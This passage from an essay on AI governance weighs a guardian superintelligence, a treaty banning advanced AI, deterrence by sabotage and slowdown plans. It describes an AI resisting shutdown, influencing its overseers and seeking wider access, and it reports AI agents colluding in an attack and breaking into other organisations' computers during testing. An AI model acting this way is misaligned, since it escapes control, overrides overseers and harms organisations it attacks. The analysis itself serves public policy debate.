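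Dissent is especially vulnerable to early detection, because a single arrest can prevent a mass uprising. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described crowds in terms of thresholds, meaning the number of others who must already be protesting before a person joins in. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first protests alone, which is enough for the second to join, and two protesters are enough for the third, until all 100 are protesting. But if the police quietly remove the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 2 sees only one protester and doesn't join, and neither does anyone else.

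Past secret police forces had only part of this power. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The Stasi had informers throughout the opposition, and thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting nearby, but local officials held them back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Knowing who the dissidents were did not save the government, because people still had to decide whether to shoot. An AI system could both identify dissidents and carry out an order to shoot them.

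AI could make a dictatorship last much longer. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5% chance of falling each year (2 points from succession, 1.5 from coups, 1 from uprisings and 0.5 from foreign powers). It would last 20 years on average and have a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of surviving a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, it would last 1,000 years on average and have a 90% chance of surviving a century. These figures are also invented, and such a regime might still fall to something nobody foresaw, such as a fault in its own AI.

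Even a neutral guardian could lock in an unjust order. In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world, and enslaved people in Haiti were winning their freedom by force. A guardian that suppressed all organised violence would have stopped them and left the slaveholders in charge. One that looked only for weapons of mass destruction would not have intervened, which is a good reason to keep a guardian's mandate narrow. Yudkowsky would answer that a system following humanity's considered wishes would recognise that slavery was wrong. Perhaps it would, but later generations would have to live with its judgement even if it was mistaken.

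### Which safeguards would survive

If a guardian is more capable than its overseers, a safeguard against it is useful only if people can apply it without the guardian's help. A guardian that works as designed could be the best defender of its own safeguards, since it would refuse an official who tried to bypass them. But people adopt safeguards in case the guardian does not work as designed, and they would then be relying on the system they wanted to check.

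Automated screening can be designed to reveal only violations. Apple announced a system like this in August 2021. Software would compare photos uploaded to its storage service with a list of known images of child abuse, and staff would see nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Such a low error rate is conceivable for detecting copies of known pictures, but not for guessing what somebody intends to do. Critics feared that governments would demand that Apple look for other material, and the company dropped the plan in December 2022.

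Cryptography can prove that a program applied a fixed list and revealed nothing else, and people can check that proof even if they could not have written the program. So this safeguard could still work for simple rules, such as a list of forbidden DNA sequences, but not for a superintelligence's own judgement about who is dangerous, because there would be no fixed rule to check.

**Divided control.** Apple had planned to use only images that appeared on the lists of child-safety organisations in at least two countries. A guardian could likewise need the consent of three out of five keyholders from different countries before acting. If each keyholder has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are is about 0.9%. This is strong protection against human plotters, but much weaker protection against the system itself, which could make the keyholders' decisions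 less independent by showing all five the same misleading evidence. Waiting for consent would also slow the guardian down, and speed is the best reason to want a superintelligent one.

A guardian's mandate could be limited in writing, but the limits would depend on how the system interprets them. A guardian told only to prevent plagues could conclude that it must also stop people from switching it off, because switching it off would make plagues more likely. Limiting its equipment is more reliable. If it can halt DNA synthesis machines but has no robots and no access to the locks in people's homes, overseers can confirm this by checking the wiring. It might still persuade people to give it more equipment or access. It would also have too little power to stop every dangerous project.

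**Expiry dates.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Ending a guardian's term would be harder because everything it had been holding back could return at once, and people might have forgotten how to do its work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. An expiry date would work best if the hardware stopped unless people renewed its authorisation, and if human police had stayed in practice. A more capable system might still get around that hardware control.

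Appeals against the guardian's decisions would help only if it acted on physical evidence that a court could check, such as whether a tank contained anthrax. A court can't find out whether someone who had bought nothing yet would have become a murderer, so the guardian would have to let some plots go further before stepping in. It would also have to act in ways that people could undo, such as holding a delivery or sealing a room. Judges would need independent experts so that they didn't have to rely mainly on the guardian's own testimony in cases against it.

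It is easier to guard against people who would abuse the system than against the system itself, and easier to oversee simple tasks than judgements about people. These are reasons to prefer a weaker system that does less and advises more, though it might miss the cleverest attackers.

### The same tests for a ban

A ban also needs people to watch for violations and punish them. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would control the rules at first, although nearly four-fifths of humanity lives in neither country. Other governments could decline to join, but members could still attack their data centres. The treaty would be more legitimate than a guardian launched by one company, but it would not be a world democracy. Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to join the council, which would help somewhat.

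False alarms would be less of a problem as long as inspectors looked for chips. If they screened 10 million commercial buildings, 100 of which hid illegal clusters, the same error rates as before would produce 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A false alarm would usually lead to an unwelcome visit to a warehouse, where inspectors could count the chips without guessing what anyone was thinking.

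The exception is military force. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because US officials believed it was connected with making nerve gas. The evidence later looked weak, and the factory had supplied a large share of the country's medicines. The draft treaty would let a member bomb a suspected AI project before the council reviewed the case. Requiring an outside panel to examine the evidence first, except in a real emergency, would reduce the danger of an attack based on weak evidence.

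Taking control of a ban's enforcement would require more people than taking control of a guardian AI, because inspectors, soldiers and officials would still have to carry out orders. American and Chinese inspectors would also be watching each other. A ban would prevent a police state run with superintelligence, but either government could still build one by using existing AI, which the treaty leaves in use, to watch its opponents. It could also use the treaty as an excuse to search their offices.

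Most of the safeguards would work better under a ban because the overseers would be checking other people rather than a system that could outthink them. A court can hear an appeal from a company that lost its chips, and a legislature can refuse to renew an inspector's powers. The draft treaty has no expiry date, so it does not make full use of this advantage. The restrictions on research are more troubling than the limits on chips, because enforcing them means asking scientists about their work and looking for forbidden ideas.

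#### Whether the present course is worse

Scher and colleagues respond to such objections by arguing that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism than their treaty. They warn that governments could combine AI surveillance, propaganda and police-state methods to concentrate power in very few hands. If a company or government built a superintelligence first and kept control of it, perhaps one to ten people would decide how to use it, such as a chief executive and a few colleagues, or a president and some advisers. Those people could do almost everything that someone who captured a guardian could do.

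That comparison favours the treaty, because two rival governments that can veto each other and still depend on human staff are much less dangerous than ten people with an obedient superintelligence. But it assumes that someone can make a superintelligence obedient, and MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone will do so in time. If they are right, the ten people would lose control too, and the main reason for the treaty is to survive rather than to protect liberty. The reply should therefore persuade mostly people who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI's researchers are.

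It also weakens over time. If better training methods eventually force inspectors into private homes, the treaty will need much of the surveillance that makes a guardian alarming, and governments could turn that surveillance against their critics. Negotiators could limit this from the start by letting inspectors look only for chips and forbidding governments to use anything else the inspectors find. They would also have to decide in advance how intrusive searches could become before they had to stop.

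## Whether there are other options

A worldwide ban and a benevolent superintelligence both aim to deal with every dangerous AI on Earth, whoever builds it. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call any measure with this reach a global solution. Aligning one system is only a local solution, because it does nothing about the next laboratory's system. They sort global solutions mainly by how many advanced AIs would exist:

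- None, because of a ban, a shortage of chips or even a war.
- One, which stops anyone from building another. Goertzel's AI nanny belongs here.
- Many, which keep each other in check.
- AI with people inside it, for example through brain implants or a computer copy of a human brain.

Merging people with AI is the option furthest from ready, since nobody can copy a human brain into a computer. A copied mind might keep its human values, which would make a takeover less likely, but those would be one person's values and might not suit everyone else. Turchin and colleagues also repeat Bostrom's warning about a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI appears that no longer needs its human parts. They think preventing this would require a police force of AIs.

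### Many AIs in balance

If thousands of AIs were about equally capable, together they could overpower any one that turned against people. Turchin and colleagues compare this to an immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from multiplying. The AIs would have different owners and aims, so one developer's mistake would matter less, and no ruler could seize power with a single system. The AIs would prevent misuse only if they also watched for it.

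The balance depends on how fast a rogue AI can improve. Suppose the other AIs are together 100 times as capable as the rogue, and their combined capability doubles every year. If the rogue doubles its own capability every six months, it gains one doubling a year on them and catches up in log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years. If it doubles every month, it catches up in

6.6 / (12 − 1) ≈ 0.6 years,

or about seven months. It might not even need to catch up, since a much weaker attacker could release a deadly virus before the others reacted.

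The AIs might also side with each other instead of with people. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately joined the attack on Hugging Face. Rival companies' models might cooperate less readily, but they are trained on much of the same text with similar methods, so they could share the same faults.

It is also unclear how to reach a balance. Turchin and colleagues suggest that laboratories could share their research so that many of them develop advanced AI at about the same time. But they also cite a finding by Bostrom and others that a race is safer with fewer teams.

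Three of the five approaches that Turchin and colleagues recommend would create AI police to stop people from building rogue systems. Many owners would share control of this surveillance, which is safer than giving control to one owner, but the surveillance would intrude on people's lives just as much.

### Better defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor making society better at withstanding attacks and accidents instead. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did, and people to stay in control of important decisions.

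Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. A criminal who wants an employee's password can ask a model to collect facts from social media and then to write a friendly email. Neither request is harmful by itself, and the model has no information about the rest of the plan. They would therefore put the main protection at later stages of the attack, in email filters and browsers that block malicious sites. Against biological weapons, they would rely on suppliers to screen orders.

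They would use the same defences against misaligned AI, which they consider a much more speculative danger. In their view, organisations will not give a system important responsibilities until it has behaved well in smaller ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before it could threaten anyone's survival. The incidents of 2026 are a problem for this argument because they show that a system can do serious harm while it is still being tested. OpenAI's agents and Claude Mythos 5 were both in testing when they broke into other organisations' computers.

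The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, also doubts that adoption will be slow. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals have been slow to adopt specialised AI for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

#### When attack is cheaper than defence

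Scher and colleagues call better defences a noble aim but an insufficient one. They think it overwhelmingly likely that AI will lead to at least one catastrophic technology that is too difficult to defend against. This could be true even if most new weapons had good defences. Suppose AI leads to 20 new kinds of weapon, and each has an independent 10% chance of being both catastrophic and unstoppable. The chance that at least one of them is comes to

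1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

They add that a defence that would eventually work may come too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) why this is likely for power grids and waterworks, which often run old software for years because they cannot shut down for an update or because its developer has gone out of business. A hacker could switch large numbers of digital thermostats on and off every few minutes, and the resulting power surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned in May 2026 that frontier models are already better than skilled people at cyberattacks, as well as faster and cheaper.

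Kapoor and Narayanan give the best reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They argue that restricting a dangerous model gains only a few months because open-weight models are so close behind. A society that relied on the restriction would then face the danger unprepared. They also point out that for years software has been better than people at finding security flaws. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. A biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so defenders can stop it at several points without a cure. They concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly protected and that the transition will not be smooth.

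Defenders can also afford to spend more than attackers. If a terrorist group has $1 million and governments have $100 billion, a defence can cost 100,000 times as much as the attack and still be affordable. That advantage disappears when the attacker is a major state or a superintelligence.

This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on keeping models secret. It is weaker against an effective worldwide ban, because nobody would then have a dangerous model for others to copy. It also helps little against weapons that nobody has thought of yet, since suppliers would not know which orders to refuse.

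#### Being able to switch AI off

Preparation could also help people stop a rogue AI. If hospitals and water companies cannot work without the internet, a government that shuts down networks to contain the AI may kill many of its own citizens, so it may hesitate for too long. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore recommends preparing society to survive such shutdowns, and considers this far more tractable than slowing AI or solving alignment. Such preparation could also make a ban easier to enforce.

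Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some protective measures conflict with controlling a superintelligence. Open-weight models and competition between developers give defenders better tools and keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, but they would also make a superintelligence harder to contain if anyone built one. Better defences therefore help more against misuse than against a takeover.

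### Powerful tools with limits

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without making it superhuman at everything. His essay *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes hard limits on the compute used to train a neural network and on the speed at which it runs. He later expanded the essay into *Keep the Future Human*, where he argues that the danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A drug-discovery program can be highly intelligent without being general, and a general assistant can work without autonomy, leaving every action to its user.

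The limit on speed would partly close a gap in the draft treaty, which lets people run existing models for as long as they like. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text as fast as a person, which would take one to ten H100 chips if each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. But if the limit applied to each copy of a model separately, a company could still run a million copies at once.

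Aguirre suggested in early 2024 that the threshold between human-level and superhuman AI might lie at about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The largest training runs have since used more than ten times that amount, so a limit there would now require returning to smaller runs, as the treaty would.

Tools also tend to turn into agents. Turchin and colleagues discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to provide superintelligence as a collection of narrow services, none of which pursues goals of its own. They cite the writer Gwern's objection that agents are more efficient, which gives people a reason to turn their tools into agents. For example, a company whose model suggests repairs to its software will save time by letting the model make them.

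Building only limited tools would mainly prevent an AI takeover. It would do less to prevent misuse, since a narrow tool for designing drugs could also design poisons, and a ruler could still use narrow tools for surveillance. Aguirre wants national and international limits, with security features in the hardware to verify them. His proposal is therefore a form of ban, with a more attractive account of what people could build instead.

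### One joint project

Governments could also build advanced AI together, so that none had to race the others. Turchin and colleagues call this an "AI CERN", after the European physics laboratory, and note that Gary Marcus has suggested something similar. A joint project could allow more time for safety work and keep the model's weights in one guarded place. If several governments had to approve each important use of the AI, none could easily take power with it.

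Unlike CERN, the joint project would need a ban on rival projects, because a secret superintelligence might let a country dominate its neighbours in a way that a secret particle collider would not. The closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments, and the negotiations failed.

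A joint project would also have to solve alignment, since a misaligned superintelligence would be just as dangerous if twenty governments owned it. If the project succeeded, its members would have a system stronger than anyone else's. That system would be another version of the guardian, though with a better claim to legitimacy than one launched by a single company.

### Deterrence through sabotage

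Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang think rival states can hold each other back without a treaty. They argue that a state that built superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore have a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. If all states know this, none will gain by starting such a project.

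They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and describe a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spy on the developers and their facilities.
2. Secretly corrupt the training run or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb them.
5. Attack many data centres, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

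A state could try to protect its project by building underground, but construction would take three to five times as long. Rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime or bribe someone inside.

The attacks that are hardest to detect deter least, because training runs often fail on their own and a victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault and start again. An open attack is a clearer warning but invites retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over a race but expects deterrence to slow AI rather than stop it permanently. It also warns that if developers became very good at resisting sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

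Deciding what should trigger an attack is also hard. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI improves a little with each model, and a data centre used to develop a dangerous system may also serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree on the ladder in advance and to let inspectors in. An AI inspector might examine a company's code and report only whether the company was building a destabilising system.

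Deterrence targets states that want to dominate others or are willing to risk losing control of AI. It does not work on a cult that wants everyone dead, and it would not stop a president from using AI against the country's own parliament. To keep AI from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues would track chips and make them switch off if they crossed a prohibited border. In 2025 they dismissed a voluntary moratorium because it had no way to verify or enforce compliance. The draft treaty provides for both, so it resembles deterrence with written rules.

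### How much monitoring remains

| Option | What it addresses best | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| People merged with AI | Takeover | Police against a more powerful successor |
| Many AIs in balance | Takeover and seizure of power | AI police able to find rogue systems anywhere |
| Better defences | Misuse | Screening by suppliers, but no world authority |
| Limited tools | Takeover | Worldwide limits on compute |
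| Joint project | Takeover caused by racing, and seizure of power by one state | A ban on rivals, and later one dominant system |
| Deterrence | Seizure of power by one state | Inspections, spying and chip tracking |

Only better defences avoid both worldwide monitoring and a dominant power, but they protect least against a superintelligence. The other options still involve one or the other, though often in a milder form. For example, counting the chips in large data centres is far less intrusive than recording everyone's conversations.

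Combining options can also allow each of them to be less strict. If restrictions keep a weapon from 90% of would-be attackers, and defences stop 90% of the remaining attacks, only 1% of would-be attackers succeed. A government relying on restrictions alone would have to stop 99% of them to do as well, which might mean searching private homes. This assumes that the two kinds of protection fail independently. Even a 1% success rate would be too high if the weapon were a germ that could kill billions.

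### A ban first, superintelligence later

A ban could also lead to a supervised transition, and the draft treaty's commentary lists conditions for this, such as years of success in alignment research. People who favour slower development over a complete halt doubt that the treaty offers a workable way out of the ban. They argue that alignment researchers need stronger models, both to study and to use as assistants, and a lot of computing power for experiments. The treaty would restrict both, so after 20 years the conditions might be hardly any closer to being met.

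The treaty's defenders reply that its council could relax the limits once developers produced credible evidence of safety. If a team needed more computing power for alignment research, the council could provide a monitored data centre. The halt would then closely resemble the slowdown that its critics want, so the two sides disagree mainly about where to stop first and how long an agreement can last.

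Supporters of a slowdown have run war games in which such agreements often broke down. If an agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting ten years but only a 40% chance of lasting thirty. That favours doing as much safety research as possible in the early years. The usual objection is that a model able to solve the hardest alignment problems may already be too dangerous to use. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement may end at a time nobody chose. Leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

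#### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 that the group calls Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but cannot avoid it forever. In the scenario, the United States and China delay it from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither has to fear the other will cut corners.

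Like Bostrom's short late pause, Plan A would halt development only when AI is close to being dangerous. Development would continue under supervision until AI matches top human experts in the mid-2030s, and then pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the economy might still double every year. People would therefore give up much less than under the treaty, but they would have to control much more capable systems.

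The treaty would stop people from discovering or publishing better training methods, while Plan A would make developers publish theirs. Outside scientists could then spot dangerous work, and companies would gain less from racing to find secret methods. But nobody can withdraw a published method, so if the agreement collapsed, every country with enough chips could use everything researchers had learned.

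A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that a government strong enough to shut down AI companies could instead take them over, using legal powers that the United States already has. A slowdown could then give a few officials control of advanced AI. Joint supervision with a rival country would make a secret takeover harder, but each government would still control the companies on its own territory.

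Plan A also ends up relying on a benevolent superintelligence. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author said that by the end of the scenario people should "mostly be handing off to the AIs". They admitted that making AIs wise enough for this might be very difficult and might not happen by default. Ten years of testing would give developers a better chance than a race would, but they would still have to decide when to trust systems more capable than themselves.

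Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that he offers Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction. Governments would have to act soon. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but that the present course will not leave enough time.
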